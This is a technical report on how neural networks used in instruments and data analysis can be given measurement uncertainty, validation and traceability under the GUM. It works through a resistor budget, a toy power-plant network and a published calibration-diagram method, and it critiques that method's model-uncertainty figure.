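# Neural Networks in Scientific Measurement and Data Analysis: Uncertainty, Validation and Traceability

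## What a measurement result must carry, and where neural networks now sit in instruments

Neural networks are computer models that learn a task from examples. Many now run inside scientific instruments, factory gauges and the programs that analyse their data. They select the data worth keeping, clean up images, convert sensor signals into lengths and temperatures, and sort objects into classes. Metrology, the science of measurement, had rules for when to trust a result long before neural networks were used this way. A result needs a stated uncertainty, software that someone has checked, and a link to a reference standard. The people who wrote those rules mostly had in mind instruments that a page of equations could describe. Laboratories and standards bodies have yet to settle how far the same rules can cover a component with millions of fitted numbers.

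The common rulebook is the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM. It grew out of a questionnaire that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures sent to national laboratories in the late 1970s. Almost all of the 21 that answered wanted one agreed way to express uncertainty, but they differed on what it should be. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, now maintains the GUM and the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which defines the field's official terms. The core text, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), requires every reported result to include a quantitative statement of its quality, because without one nobody can compare the result with another or with a specification.

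### One resistor and three lines of uncertainty

The measurand is the quantity that a laboratory sets out to determine, such as the resistance of a component. How carefully the laboratory must define it depends on the accuracy it needs. For example, the definition of a one-metre steel bar's length must include the temperature and pressure if the laboratory needs the length to a micrometre, but not if millimetre accuracy is enough.

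The laboratory measures the voltage V across the component and the current I through it, and computes R = V/I. This equation is the measurement model, the function that turns input quantities into a value of the measurand. As an example, JCGM gives five pairs of simultaneous readings, which average 4.9990 V and 19.6610 mA. They come from an alternating-current circuit, where the ratio is called impedance, but the arithmetic is the same. The five ratios range from 253.49 to 254.84 Ω, and their mean is 254.26 Ω.

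The GUM expresses each source of doubt about a result as a standard uncertainty, which is an uncertainty given as a standard deviation, and it allows two ways of finding one. A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated observations. The five ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.53 Ω, and dividing by the square root of five gives 0.236 Ω for their mean. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a maker's specification, a calibration certificate, a handbook or experience. JCGM's example includes only the scatter, so we assume here that the makers guarantee the voltmeter to within 5 mV and the ammeter to within 0.02 mA. When there is no reason to prefer one value within such limits over another, the GUM treats them all as equally likely, and the standard uncertainty is the half-width divided by √3. Multiplying this by the change in R per unit change in the input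 (1/I for the voltage, V/I² for the current) converts it to ohms.

| Source of uncertainty | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Effect on the resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the five ratios | Type A | 0.236 Ω | 0.236 Ω |
| Voltmeter, limits of ±5 mV (assumed) | Type B | 2.9 mV | 0.147 Ω |
| Ammeter, limits of ±0.02 mA (assumed) | Type B | 0.0115 mA | 0.149 Ω |
| Combined | | | 0.32 Ω |

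A table like this is called an uncertainty budget. The squares of independent uncertainties add, so the combined uncertainty is √(0.236² + 0.147² + 0.149²) = 0.32 Ω. To get a range that very probably contains the measurand, the laboratory multiplies this by a coverage factor, typically between 2 and 3. A factor of 2 gives a coverage interval of 254.26 ± 0.63 Ω, with a probability of about 95% if the remaining uncertainty is normally distributed. Because the largest uncertainty in the table comes from only five readings, the GUM's correction for small samples raises the factor to about 2.2 and the half-width to 0.69 Ω.

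The budget is only as good as its list of sources. In JCGM's data, the current tended to read low when the voltage read high. An analyst who treats the two as unrelated gets the same resistance but a scatter of 0.204 Ω instead of 0.236 Ω. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the newer introduction to the whole suite, warns that omitting a meaningful source or making an unjustified simplification of this kind can make results incompatible and lead to wrong decisions about whether a product conforms. An effect that nobody has recognised cannot enter the budget and makes the result wrong by an unknown amount, so JCGM says that no framework replaces "critical thinking, intellectual honesty and professional skill".

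The definition of uncertainty is still under discussion. The 2008 text defines it as a parameter that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, and the 2023 text as the doubt that remains after the measurement. The budget above is the same under either definition. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of the committee's January session, about 450 people gave an opinion on the "doubt" wording at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds favoured making it official, though half also asked for more justification. The committee kept the older wording in the fourth VIM draft, which it sent out for a vote.

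### Calibration, traceability and a checked spreadsheet

The voltmeter's 5 mV limit is meaningful only because someone has compared voltmeters with known voltages. JCGM defines instrument calibration in the VIM as a process with two steps. The first step establishes the relation between the values of measurement standards and the instrument's indications, with uncertainties for both. The second uses that relation to convert later indications into measurement results.

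A thermometer example in the GUM shows both steps, and also a limit that will be important for networks. Comparing eleven thermometer readings between 21 and 27 °C with known reference temperatures gives eleven small corrections. A straight line fitted to these corrections predicts the correction for any other reading. The prediction has a standard uncertainty of about 0.001 °C near 24 °C. At 30 °C, outside the range of the comparisons, the formula gives 0.0041 °C. This figure assumes that the corrections still follow the line above 27 °C, which the eleven readings cannot confirm.

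JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability*, the VIM's entry for the term, treats traceability as a property of a measurement result, not of an instrument. A result is traceable if it can be related to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty. A certificate for a standard resistor is one link in such a chain. JCGM uses the example of a nominally 10 Ω resistor whose certificate gives 10.000742 Ω ± 129 µΩ at 23 °C, with 99% confidence. Dividing the 129 µΩ by 2.58, the factor for 99% under a normal distribution, gives a standard uncertainty of 50 µΩ. That is five parts in a million, about 250 times better than the measurement above, so a laboratory could substitute this resistor for the unknown component and check whether its meters and calculations give the right value.

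The arithmetic needs its own check, usually of a spreadsheet that turns the meter readings into the reported result. Software validation means showing by evidence that software meets the needs of its intended use. NIST's *Good Laboratory Practice for Software Quality Assurance* (2019), a procedure from the US standards agency for metrology laboratories, counts even a home-made spreadsheet as software engineering. The metrologist compares the formulas line by line with the written procedure and repeats calculations by hand. Two spreadsheets written by different people and run on the same data should agree down to the intermediate steps. The metrologist repeats these checks after any modification. For R = V/I they take minutes, and they work because there is a written formula to compare the cells with.

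### From a fitted line to a trained network

A neural network has many more fitted numbers than the thermometer's line, which has only a slope and an intercept. The network consists of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curved function to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, which may be a length, a cleaned image or a probability for each of several classes. Convolutional networks slide one small set of weights across a whole image, so they respond to an edge or a pore wherever it lies. They are the dominant type in manufacturing metrology, according to *Machine learning for metrology in manufacturing* (Lanza, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a keynote review for CIRP, the international academy for production engineering.

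Training starts with random weights and examples with known answers, such as photographs of cut metal edges paired with the roughness a reference instrument measured on each. A program runs the examples through the network, computes the errors in the outputs, works out which small change to each weight would reduce them, and makes those changes. It repeats this many thousands of times. The errors on the training examples become small, but this would also happen if the network had merely memorised the examples, a failure known as overfitting. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training as a test set and report the average error on those.

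Tatzel and León, whose work Lanza and colleagues review, trained a convolutional network to estimate the roughness of laser-cut edges from ordinary colour photographs, with a mean error between 3.2 and 4.8 µm against three-dimensional reference data. From a mean error of, say, 4 µm, a user can predict the average error over many edges drawn from the same source as the test edges, but knows much less about the error for any single edge. The mean is 4 µm if a hundred estimates are each off by 4 µm, and also if ninety are off by 1 µm and ten by 31 µm. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, would distinguish the two cases (4 µm against about 10 µm), but it would not identify which ten estimates were far off.

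The average also treats the reference values as true, although they have uncertainties of their own, and it holds only for the metal, laser and camera of the test set. A new lamp in the workshop may be enough to cause a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. The thermometer at 30 °C had the same problem, but a temperature outside 21 to 27 °C is easy to notice, whereas a photograph has no scale to show that it is outside the range. Lanza and colleagues make the general point that metrological accuracy concerns closeness to a true value, whereas the usual machine learning scores describe how a model did on a dataset.

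The GUM's wording is broad enough to include a trained network, because JCGM allows a measurement model to be determined by experiment or to exist only as an algorithm. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) accordingly treat a trained network as the measurement model in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, a review from the UK's National Physical Laboratory. They note that the network could in principle be written out as equations, but that these would generally have no plain physical meaning. This report calls such a component a learned model, meaning a measurement model, or part of one, whose form comes from training on data.

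### Words that mean two things

The word "calibration" causes the most confusion. To a metrologist it means the comparison with standards described above. In machine learning it usually means confidence calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a network outputs and how often it is right. If a network labels dark spots in a set of scans as pores with a probability of 90%, and about nine in ten of them are pores, its confidence is well calibrated at that level. This test involves no measurement standard. It compares the network's output only with the labels, so a network could pass perfectly even if all the labels came from one mistaken expert. A voltmeter can be calibrated in the metrologist's sense without outputting any probabilities. When the JCGM working group responsible for the GUM held a workshop on artificial intelligence in November 2025, one of the main conclusions JCGM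 recorded was the need for terminology that both communities recognise.

Machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Adel and colleagues define the aleatoric part as the uncertainty in the input data and the epistemic part as the uncertainty in the statistical model that makes the prediction. More training examples usually reduce the epistemic part but not the sensor noise.

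The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not correspond to the one between Type A and Type B. Type A and Type B are ways of evaluating an uncertainty, and JCGM states explicitly that they imply no difference in the nature of what is evaluated. Camera noise is aleatoric whether a laboratory takes the same picture fifty times (Type A) or copies the figure from the camera's data sheet (Type B). An engineer who trains ten networks from ten random starting points and takes the spread of their answers has made a Type A evaluation of epistemic uncertainty. The spread may miss part of that uncertainty, because all ten networks may share a mistake that was in the training data.

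In the GUM's terms, the epistemic part is model uncertainty. JCGM mentions that uncertainty from the mathematical model contributes to the result, but the resistor's budget omits it because Ohm's law describes an ordinary resistor far better than these meters can measure it. Adel and colleagues think that the epistemic uncertainty of learned models is often larger than that of models built from physics. If so, model uncertainty may be the largest entry in the budget for a measurement that uses a network, although classical budgets could mostly omit it.

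### Where the networks sit

A measurement proceeds from settings to raw data, then to a value, and finally to a decision. Lanza and colleagues sort a large literature by the stage at which a learned model enters. Their cases come from manufacturing, but models enter at much the same stages in a physics laboratory or an observatory.

A network can be used at the start of the measurement process to choose which data to take or keep. In X-ray computed tomography, a machine takes X-ray images of an object from many angles, and a program reconstructs a three-dimensional image from these projections. Schneider and colleagues used a convolutional network to score how much each projection would help make a defect visible in a region of interest, and an optimisation program then picked a small subset. In synthetic studies, about 4% of the usual number of projections sufficed, with limited loss of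 information. At a particle collider, the selection happens after the collisions, when a trigger system permanently discards the data from most of them. In both cases, any data that a network wrongly leaves out are absent from the rest of the analysis, and later stages cannot detect the omission.

Neural networks also clean and reconstruct images, and many examples again come from tomography. Tsamos and colleagues, at Germany's federal materials-testing institute BAM, built a network that removes noise and blur from tomography slices, and trained it on artefact-free images from simulated scans. Bellens and colleagues used a network to fill in projections that the machine never took. This made scans six times as fast, and they reported no loss of fidelity in dimensional measurements or pore inspection. But part of the final image then depends on what the network learned from other objects,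 so the network may misrepresent a real flaw that those objects did not have. Lanza and colleagues consider it a critical challenge for models trained on synthetic data to stay accurate despite the small, device-specific variations of real instruments.

Further along, a network can convert signals into values, as in the roughness example. The best commercial example again involves X-rays. A CIRP keynote in 2022 described machine learning for tomography as a recent development, and by 2026 two large makers of measuring equipment, Hexagon and ZEISS, were selling it. In one case from turbine-blade manufacturing, Hexagon's AI toolbox cut the mean deviation in pore measurements from 188 µm to 36 µm. For these numbers, the keynote cites a customer story on Hexagon's website about Safran Tech, the research centre of the aircraft-engine maker Safran. The fivefold improvement is large, and it would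 be odd to dismiss it because a vendor reported it, but it compares two averages. An inspector examining one suspicious pore still needs an uncertainty interval for that pore, which the mean deviation of 36 µm does not provide.

Learned models are now used in calibration too. Thermocouples, which infer temperature from a voltage, drift when they stay hot for long. The National Physical Laboratory has developed one that contains a small metal ingot with a known melting point. The indicated temperature holds steady while the ingot melts, and the gap between that plateau and the known melting point shows how far the thermocouple has drifted. People used to find the start of the plateau by eye. Adel and colleagues describe a learned model that now finds it automatically and attaches an uncertainty, using a few interpretable parameters that describe the plateau's shape. The model is simpler than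 a deep network, which is a good part of its appeal for nuclear waste stores and aerospace heat treatment.

Networks can output labels, such as pore or no pore and pass or fail, as well as numbers. In another study from the CIRP keynote, Zhang and colleagues used a network to find defects in X-ray scans of weld seams. A program then drew the smallest box around each defect and converted the box to a length, and the lengths agreed with manual measurements to within 0.1 mm. That agreement covers only the defects the network found, so the sizing error can be small even when the network misses defects. Classical uncertainty rules offer little guidance on labels, because a label has no magnitude to which a plus-or-minus could apply. The draft fourth edition of the VIM covers properties expressed as labels more fully than the third, and takes most of its terms for them from a vocabulary written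 for clinical laboratories.

Finally, a network can stand in for a simulator or a slow physics calculation. Before a structured-light scanner measures a part, an engineer may want to know which areas of the surface it will capture. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict this from the part's shape, the scanner's settings and a physics-based simulation of the projector. Its coverage maps matched real scans better than those from methods that consider only the line of sight. Lanza and colleagues identify glossy and concave parts as the cases where combining physics and learning in this way helps. Virtual measurement goes further and replaces the instrument. De Mattos and colleagues used a network to predict two properties of polyethylene in an industrial reactor, the solids concentration and the melt flow index, from process data. This is attractive where a plant can test only a sample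 of its output, but most of the output then has no physical measurement against which to check the network's predictions.

A sceptical customer can ask how wrong the resistor's measured value could be, how anyone would know, and what the value is tied to, and get quick answers. The value could be wrong by a few tenths of an ohm, according to an uncertainty budget that anyone can recompute. A hand calculation or a measurement of the standard resistor would expose a slip in the spreadsheet. The value is traceable to national standards through the certificates of two meters. When a neural network is part of the measurement, the customer needs to ask the same questions, including how wrong the network itself can be, but they no longer have quick answers.

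## Entering a neural network in an uncertainty budget

A laboratory that replaces Ohm's law with a trained network still knows the uncertainties of its meters and can calculate their effect on the output. The GUM offers two methods for this, and both work on networks, but neither includes the network's own error. The laboratory must evaluate that error separately and enter it on its own line in the budget. The value entered depends heavily on exactly what the laboratory evaluates.

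### From input uncertainties to output uncertainty

In the resistor's budget, we converted each meter's uncertainty to ohms by multiplying it by the change in R per unit change in the reading. JCGM calls these multipliers sensitivity coefficients, and the rule that combines them the law of propagation of uncertainty. For a measurement model Y = f(X₁, …, Xₙ) whose inputs have unrelated errors, the law is

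u²(y) = (∂f/∂x₁)² u²(x₁) + … + (∂f/∂xₙ)² u²(xₙ)

where u(x₁) is the standard uncertainty of the first input and ∂f/∂x₁ is the slope of the model in that input. If two inputs tend to err together, the formula gains a term for their covariance.

A network's slopes are easy to obtain. Training already requires the derivative of the error with respect to every weight, and the same chain rule, applied layer by layer, gives the derivative of the output with respect to every input. As an illustration, take a toy network that estimates a power plant's output P in megawatts from the air temperature t in degrees Celsius:

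P = 480 − 2 r(t − 5) − r(t − 20)

Here r is a rectified linear unit, a function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Many modern networks use it between layers. At 15 °C only the first unit is active and the slope is −2 MW per degree, so a thermometer with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 °C contributes 1.0 MW to the uncertainty. At 25 °C both units are active and the slope is −3 MW per degree, so the same thermometer contributes 1.5 MW.

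The calculation also works for networks of practical size. Among the cases that Lanza and colleagues review, Jungmann and colleagues propagated uncertainties through a network that predicts transistor parameters from process and geometry data. Lin and colleagues did the same for an optical angle sensor and checked the result by simulation.

Because the law uses the slope at a single point, it is exact only for a model that is linear in its inputs. At 20 °C the toy network has a kink, and the law gives 1.0 MW or 1.5 MW depending on which side we take the slope. In a more extreme example from JCGM, the share of bromine molecules that contain one atom of each stable isotope is 2x(1 − x), where x is the abundance of the lighter isotope. This curve peaks at x = 0.5, where its slope is zero, so the law gives an uncertainty of zero no matter how poorly the chemist knows x.

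The Monte Carlo method, which JCGM set out in Supplement 1 to the GUM in 2008, does not need slopes. The laboratory assigns each input a probability distribution, such as a normal distribution around 20 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A program then repeatedly draws a random value for each input, runs the network and stores the output. The mean of the stored outputs is the estimate, their standard deviation is the standard uncertainty, and the shortest range that holds 95% of them can serve as the coverage interval. For the toy network at 20 °C, the estimate is 449.8 MW and the standard uncertainty is 1.26 MW. The estimate is slightly below the 450 MW that the network returns at exactly 20 °C, because the output falls faster above 20 °C than it rises below it. According to Lanza and colleagues, Supplement 1 recommends a million draws for a 95% interval. A small network can run that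 many in seconds, but a large image network may take too long.

### Why both methods leave out the network's own error

If the thermometer were perfect, every input uncertainty in the law of propagation would be zero, so the output uncertainty would be zero too, however poor the network. The Monte Carlo program would run the same input a million times and get the same output each time. In JCGM's description, the method propagates probability distributions through a mathematical model of measurement, which stays fixed throughout.

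A bad network can even reduce the calculated uncertainty. If a network learned nothing and returned 450 MW for every input, its slopes would be zero, and so would its calculated uncertainty, however large the thermometer's uncertainty. This is one reason Adel and colleagues put model quality at the base of their seven requirements for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning. An uncertainty evaluation cannot account for relationships in the data that the model failed to capture. They also point out that propagating input uncertainties through a fixed model ignores the uncertainty of its fitted parameters, which comes partly from errors in the training data.

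For Ohm's law the omission does no harm. For a network, the laboratory needs some way to put the model's error into the model.

### JCGM's rules for imperfect models

In 2020, JCGM published GUM-6, the part of the GUM on developing and using measurement models. It explains how to account for effects that the basic model omits. If a laboratory knows the size of such an effect, it should add a correction to the model and include the correction's uncertainty. JCGM rejects omitting a known correction and quoting a wider uncertainty instead. If the laboratory knows that an effect exists but not its size or direction, it should add a random term with a mean of zero or multiply by a random factor with a mean of one. This leaves the estimate unchanged but increases its uncertainty.

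One of JCGM's examples is the amount of cadmium that acid dissolves from ceramic tableware. The basic formula needs only a concentration, a volume and an area. The acid's strength, the duration and the temperature also affect the result, so the full model multiplies the formula by three factors, each equal to one. The temperature factor has a relative uncertainty of 6%, and the other two have about 0.1% each. The factors leave the reported amount of cadmium unchanged but raise its relative uncertainty from 7.7% to 9.7%.

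JCGM also treats uncertainty about the choice of model as "just another contribution" to the total uncertainty. Its example is a set of 24 measurements of copper in flour, one of them far too high. Four reasonable statistical models give estimates between 3.21 and 3.39 µg/g, with standard uncertainties between 0.14 and 0.19 µg/g. The analyst can average the four, which gives 3.25 ± 0.17 µg/g.

GUM-6 allows for a network's error but gives no method for estimating its size, and some of its advice suits simpler models better. To check a model across its range, JCGM considers it usually sufficient to test the extremes and a few cases in between. That is sensible for a pH calibration curve, which has one input and bends gently. But a network with four inputs has sixteen combinations of extremes, and one whose input is a photograph has too many to test.

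JCGM warns that using a fitted model beyond the span of its data is generally unsafe, and this applies fully to neural networks. If the toy network's training data stopped at 37 °C, its slope at 60 °C would still be −3, and both methods of propagation would still give 1.5 MW. By contrast, the calculated uncertainty of the thermometer's fitted line in the GUM was larger at 30 °C than at 24 °C.

### A calibration diagram for a network

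Researchers at the University of Naples Federico II and their colleagues have turned these rules into a procedure. Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models*, evaluate the uncertainty of a trained network and compare it with the uncertainty from the inputs. Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*, combine the two when the network's part is too large to neglect. They start from the equation

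Y = ĥ(X₁, …, Xₙ) = f∗(X₁, …, Xₙ) + E

in which ĥ is the trained network, f∗ is the true but unknown relation between the inputs and the measurand, and E is the network's error. Part of E is systematic, and a correction can remove it. The rest is random and becomes the model's line in the budget, much like the uncertain factors for cadmium.

The equation assumes that the inputs determine the measurand. If the output of a power plant also depends on turbine wear, which is not among the inputs, the output can vary even when the inputs are the same. E must then include this variation, which further training cannot remove.

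Angrisani and colleagues relate the model's uncertainty to "definitional uncertainty", which should be negligible according to the VIM. The two match only loosely, because definitional uncertainty comes from an incomplete description of the measurand, such as a steel bar's length given without a temperature, whereas a plant's output is equally well defined whichever network estimates it. The 2026 paper acknowledges in a footnote that modelling choices do not affect the definition and belong in E, which seems the better view.

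To evaluate E, they calibrate the network as if it were an instrument. They set aside data with known values of the measurand. For each known value, they collect 30 different sets of inputs, and the network makes a prediction from each set. The known value minus the mean of the 30 predictions is the bias at that point, and the dispersion of the predictions gives a standard uncertainty. The points for all the known values form a calibration diagram. A straight line through them corrects the bias, and a band around the line gives the model uncertainty for any later prediction. The procedure needs only reference data and the finished network, so it also works for a network that someone else trained.

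They first tried it on a bridge circuit with a voltage source and three known resistors, where a formula derived from Kirchhoff's laws gives the fourth, unknown resistance exactly. A network trained on 5,000 simulated circuits had a root-mean-square error of 84 Ω over a range of 100 to 5,000 Ω. Its calibration uncertainty came close to the 1% target at many points, and its result for a real 1,100 Ω resistor disagreed with the formula by more than the uncertainties allowed. The network needed more data, as the diagram had indicated. When the team trained a second network on 490,000 circuits, with the resistances 1 Ω apart instead of 100 Ω, the error fell to 17 Ω and the result for the real resistor agreed with the formula.

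### The power-plant budget

A plant that combines gas and steam turbines has no such convenient formula, since a physical model would require solving a large set of nonlinear thermodynamic equations. Angrisani and colleagues used public data from a real plant whose output ranged from 420 to 496 MW. The inputs were air temperature, pressure and humidity, and the vacuum in the steam condenser. They added 5% random noise to every input to imitate measurement error. A network with two hidden layers of ten units reached a root-mean-square error of 4.7 MW.

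The 2026 paper takes one set of readings and assigns uncertainties typical of inexpensive sensors. A million Monte Carlo draws give an output of 451.0 MW, with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 MW from the inputs. The calibration diagram gives about 0.6 MW for the model. The square root of 1.5² + 0.6² is 1.6 MW, but the paper reports 1.7 MW, presumably because it rounds only at the end.

In 2025 they had called almost the same model term, 0.14% of the output, negligible. The inputs contributed 0.77%, or about 3.5 MW, with the sensors assumed there. A network can therefore be accurate enough for a plant with poor sensors but become a noticeable part of the uncertainty budget when the sensors improve.

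Adding squares gives a standard uncertainty but not the shape of the distribution, which matters for the coverage interval. The 2026 method finds the shape by sampling in two layers:

1. The program draws M sets of inputs from their distributions and runs the network on each, as in Supplement 1.
2. For each of the M outputs, it looks up the correction and the model uncertainty in the calibration diagram, and draws Q values from a normal distribution with that spread.
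3. It pools all M × Q values and takes their mean, their standard deviation and the shortest range that holds 95% of them.

One draw per output would give the same distribution if M were large enough. The second layer saves time because drawing a random error takes much less computation than running a network. The power-plant calculation took less than a second with small samples.

| Method | 95% interval (MW) | Width (MW) |
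|---|---|---|
| Supplement 1, inputs only | 448.3 to 453.4 | 5.1 |
| Sum of squares, assuming a normal distribution | 447.8 to 454.4 | 6.6 |
| Two-layer sampling | 448.0 to 454.1 | 6.1 |

The two-layer interval is wider than the one from the inputs alone because it includes the model's uncertainty. It is narrower than the one from the sum of squares because the distribution from the inputs has short tails. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 MW would have a 95% interval 5.9 MW wide, not 5.1 MW.

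### One prediction or the mean of thirty

The combination is sound, but the 0.6 MW that goes into it looks too small. The network's root-mean-square error was 4.7 MW, almost eight times as much.

The 0.6 MW in the 2026 paper could be either the scatter of the 30 predictions or the uncertainty of their mean, because the paper describes a Type A evaluation "from the dispersion of the predictions". In the 2025 paper, whose calibration procedure the later one follows, Angrisani and colleagues define the standard uncertainty as "the dispersion of the prediction mean". The mean of 30 values scatters less than a single value by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. If 0.6 MW is the uncertainty of the mean, a single prediction near 451 MW has a standard uncertainty of about 3.3 MW.

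The same kind of division was correct for the resistor because the laboratory reported the mean of its five readings. A plant operator has one set of readings and needs the uncertainty of the single prediction made from it.

Some of the network's error comes from the noise that the researchers added, and we should not include that part in the network's line of the budget if the sensors already have their own line. For air pressure, 5% noise is about 50 mbar, more than the whole 40 mbar range in the data, so the network can have learned very little from the pressure. We can roughly estimate the total effect of the noise from the 2025 paper, where the mean squared error was 31.1 MW² with 10% noise and 21.8 MW² with 5%. If the contribution of the noise grows with the square of its size, it accounts for 3.1 of the 21.8 MW². However, a network learns to rely less on noisy inputs, so the contribution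 may grow more slowly. If it grows in simple proportion, it accounts for 9.3 MW². The remaining root-mean-square error is 4.3 MW in the first case and 3.5 MW in the second. These figures are approximate because the two networks also had different numbers of layers, but most of the error does not seem to come from the added noise.

The estimate also confirms the reading of the 2025 paper. Even a noise variance of 3.1 MW² would make single predictions scatter by about 1.8 MW, so 0.6 MW is very unlikely to be the scatter of single predictions.

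The next table shows the effect on the interval, assuming normal distributions for the last three rows. The last column estimates how often the published interval, 448.0 to 454.1 MW, would contain the true output.

| Model term | Its size (MW) | Combined with 1.5 MW | 95% interval | Share of cases inside the published interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 30 predictions, as published | 0.6 | 1.7 | ± 3 MW | 95%, as stated |
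| Single prediction, less the larger noise estimate | 2.5 | 2.9 | ± 5.7 MW | about 70% |
| Single prediction | 3.3 | 3.6 | ± 7.1 MW | about 60% |
| Error over the whole range, less the smaller noise estimate | 4.3 | 4.6 | ± 9.0 MW | about 50% |

By any of these estimates, a realistic interval would be about two to three times as wide as the published one, and the network would contribute more to it than the sensors do. Angrisani and colleagues warn that an interval that ignores the model could lead to errors in dispatching power to the grid, but their own interval would carry much of the same risk. They do not report how many of their held-out cases fall inside such intervals, which would show directly whether the intervals are wide enough.

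The second case in the 2026 paper, the charge remaining in a lithium battery, has the same problem. The network's root-mean-square error was 2.69 percentage points. The calibration diagram, again with 30 cases for each known value, gave a model uncertainty of about 0.3 points, and the inputs contributed 1.4 points. The published interval runs from 83.5% to 88.4%, or about ± 2.5 points. For a single prediction, the model uncertainty is 0.3 × √30, or 1.6 points, which widens the interval to about ± 4.2 points.

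To fix this, the laboratory should use the scatter of the 30 predictions without dividing it by √30. The two-layer sampling can stay as it is. The smaller figure, 0.6 MW, also belongs in the budget as the uncertainty of the bias correction, but adding it in quadrature to the 3.3 MW scatter raises the total only to 3.4 MW.

### Why more readings do not remove the model's error

An operator generally cannot get the smaller uncertainty by averaging 30 readings taken within a few minutes. The plant is in one state during that time, so the network receives nearly the same inputs and makes nearly the same error each time. The 30 predictions in the calibration data, by contrast, came from 30 different sets of conditions.

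Suppose that each of 100 readings has a random uncertainty of 1.0, in any unit, and that the model adds an error with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 that is the same for all of them. Averaging reduces only the random part, and the uncertainty of the mean is

√(1.0²/100 + 0.5²) = √(0.01 + 0.25) = 0.51

Leaving out the model gives an uncertainty of 0.10 for the mean of the 100 readings. Including it in the budget of each reading, but then treating the 100 results as independent, gives 0.11, which is hardly better. Even with a million readings, the uncertainty of the mean would be 0.50. For a single reading, the model raises the uncertainty only from 1.0 to 1.12. A model error that is small in the budget for one reading can therefore dominate the budget for an average, and scientific results are often averages over thousands or millions of objects.

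JCGM makes the same point in GUM-6 with an example that doesn't involve a neural network. A laboratory calibrates ten 1 kΩ resistors against one standard resistor with an uncertainty of 0.1 Ω and then connects them in series. An error of 0.1 Ω in the standard makes all ten values wrong by 0.1 Ω in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the chain is 1 Ω. The formula for independent errors gives 0.32 Ω, which JCGM calls incorrect.

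In a simulation, the analyst can account for this by drawing the model's error once and applying it to every reading in the set. The two-layer method draws a new error for every sample, which is correct for a single result. If an analyst ran it separately for 100 readings and averaged the results as if they were independent, the shared error's contribution to the uncertainty would come out too small.

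In practice, model errors are usually only partly shared between readings. A network may read high on cold days and low on hot ones, so that its errors partly cancel over a year but not over a week in January. The analyst needs to know how the errors at different inputs are correlated, which a calibration diagram with one uncertainty for each output value does not show. If a laboratory wants only the difference between two similar parts measured with the same network, the shared error cancels. With the numbers above, the uncertainty of the difference between two readings is √(1.0² + 1.0²) = 1.4, with no contribution from the model.

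### Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

Another limitation of the calibration diagram is that it gives the same model uncertainty to every prediction of 451 MW, whether the inputs were ordinary or unlike anything in the training data. Several machine-learning methods calculate a separate uncertainty for each input.

The simplest method is an ensemble, a group of networks like the ten in the earlier example of a Type A evaluation. The spread of their outputs gives the model uncertainty. The developer can also train each network on a different part of the data. The networks tend to agree where training data are plentiful and may diverge where they are scarce. Hoffmann and colleagues, in a study that Lanza and colleagues review, used an ensemble to reconstruct the shape of optical surfaces from interference patterns. It gave an uncertainty for each pixel as well as for whole images, and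 it performed robustly when the instrument was out of adjustment or the data were noisy. An ensemble requires several rounds of training. When the reported value is the mean of ten networks, dividing their spread by √10 is not justified, because the networks learned from the same or overlapping data and their errors are therefore not independent.

Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. If the program keeps doing this after training, the same input gives a slightly different output on each run, and the spread of these outputs serves as the model uncertainty. Dey and colleagues used 50 such runs for each prediction of wear on a milling tool.

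The method is cheap, but the spread depends on a setting that the developer chooses. For a single layer that adds up weighted inputs, with each input dropped with probability p and the others scaled up to compensate, the standard deviation of the output is

√(p/(1 − p)) × √(w₁²x₁² + … + wₙ²xₙ²)

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights. With the same weights and inputs, a dropout rate of 0.5 gives three times the spread of a rate of 0.1. Developers usually choose the rate that gives the most accurate predictions, and there is no reason why this rate should also give the right uncertainty. In the formula, the spread does not shrink as the training data grow unless the weights themselves change, although more data should make the model less uncertain.

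A Bayesian neural network has the best theoretical foundation of these methods. It assigns a probability distribution to every weight instead of a single number. The developer starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what is plausible before seeing any data, and the training data turn it into a posterior distribution. Each set of weights w drawn from the posterior gives a prediction f(x, w) and, if the developer models the noise as well, a noise variance σ²(x, w). The total variance at input x is

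Var(Y) = average of σ²(x, w) over the posterior + variance of f(x, w) over the posterior

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Heidary and colleagues used a separate network to evaluate each part for cylinder radii measured with a non-contact measuring arm. The aleatoric model was more accurate than classical geometric methods.

The exact posterior is impractical to compute for all but small networks. Developers therefore use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution as closely as possible to the posterior. The quality of the stated uncertainty then depends on the approximation as well as on the prior. According to Adel and colleagues, attempts to make uncertainty evaluation computationally feasible for large networks usually sacrifice some of the principles that metrology requires.

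Lanza and colleagues arrange all of these methods in a decision tree according to how they fit the GUM.

| Branch of the tree | Methods | Source of the model term |
|---|---|---|
| GUM core text and Supplements 1 and 2 | Law of propagation, Monte Carlo sampling of the inputs | None |
| GUM-6 | Bayesian networks, dropout sampling | Spread over possible weights |
| Beyond the GUM | Ensembles | Spread over separately trained networks |
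| Beyond the GUM | Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data | Errors against reference values |

A separate branch holds networks that output class labels.

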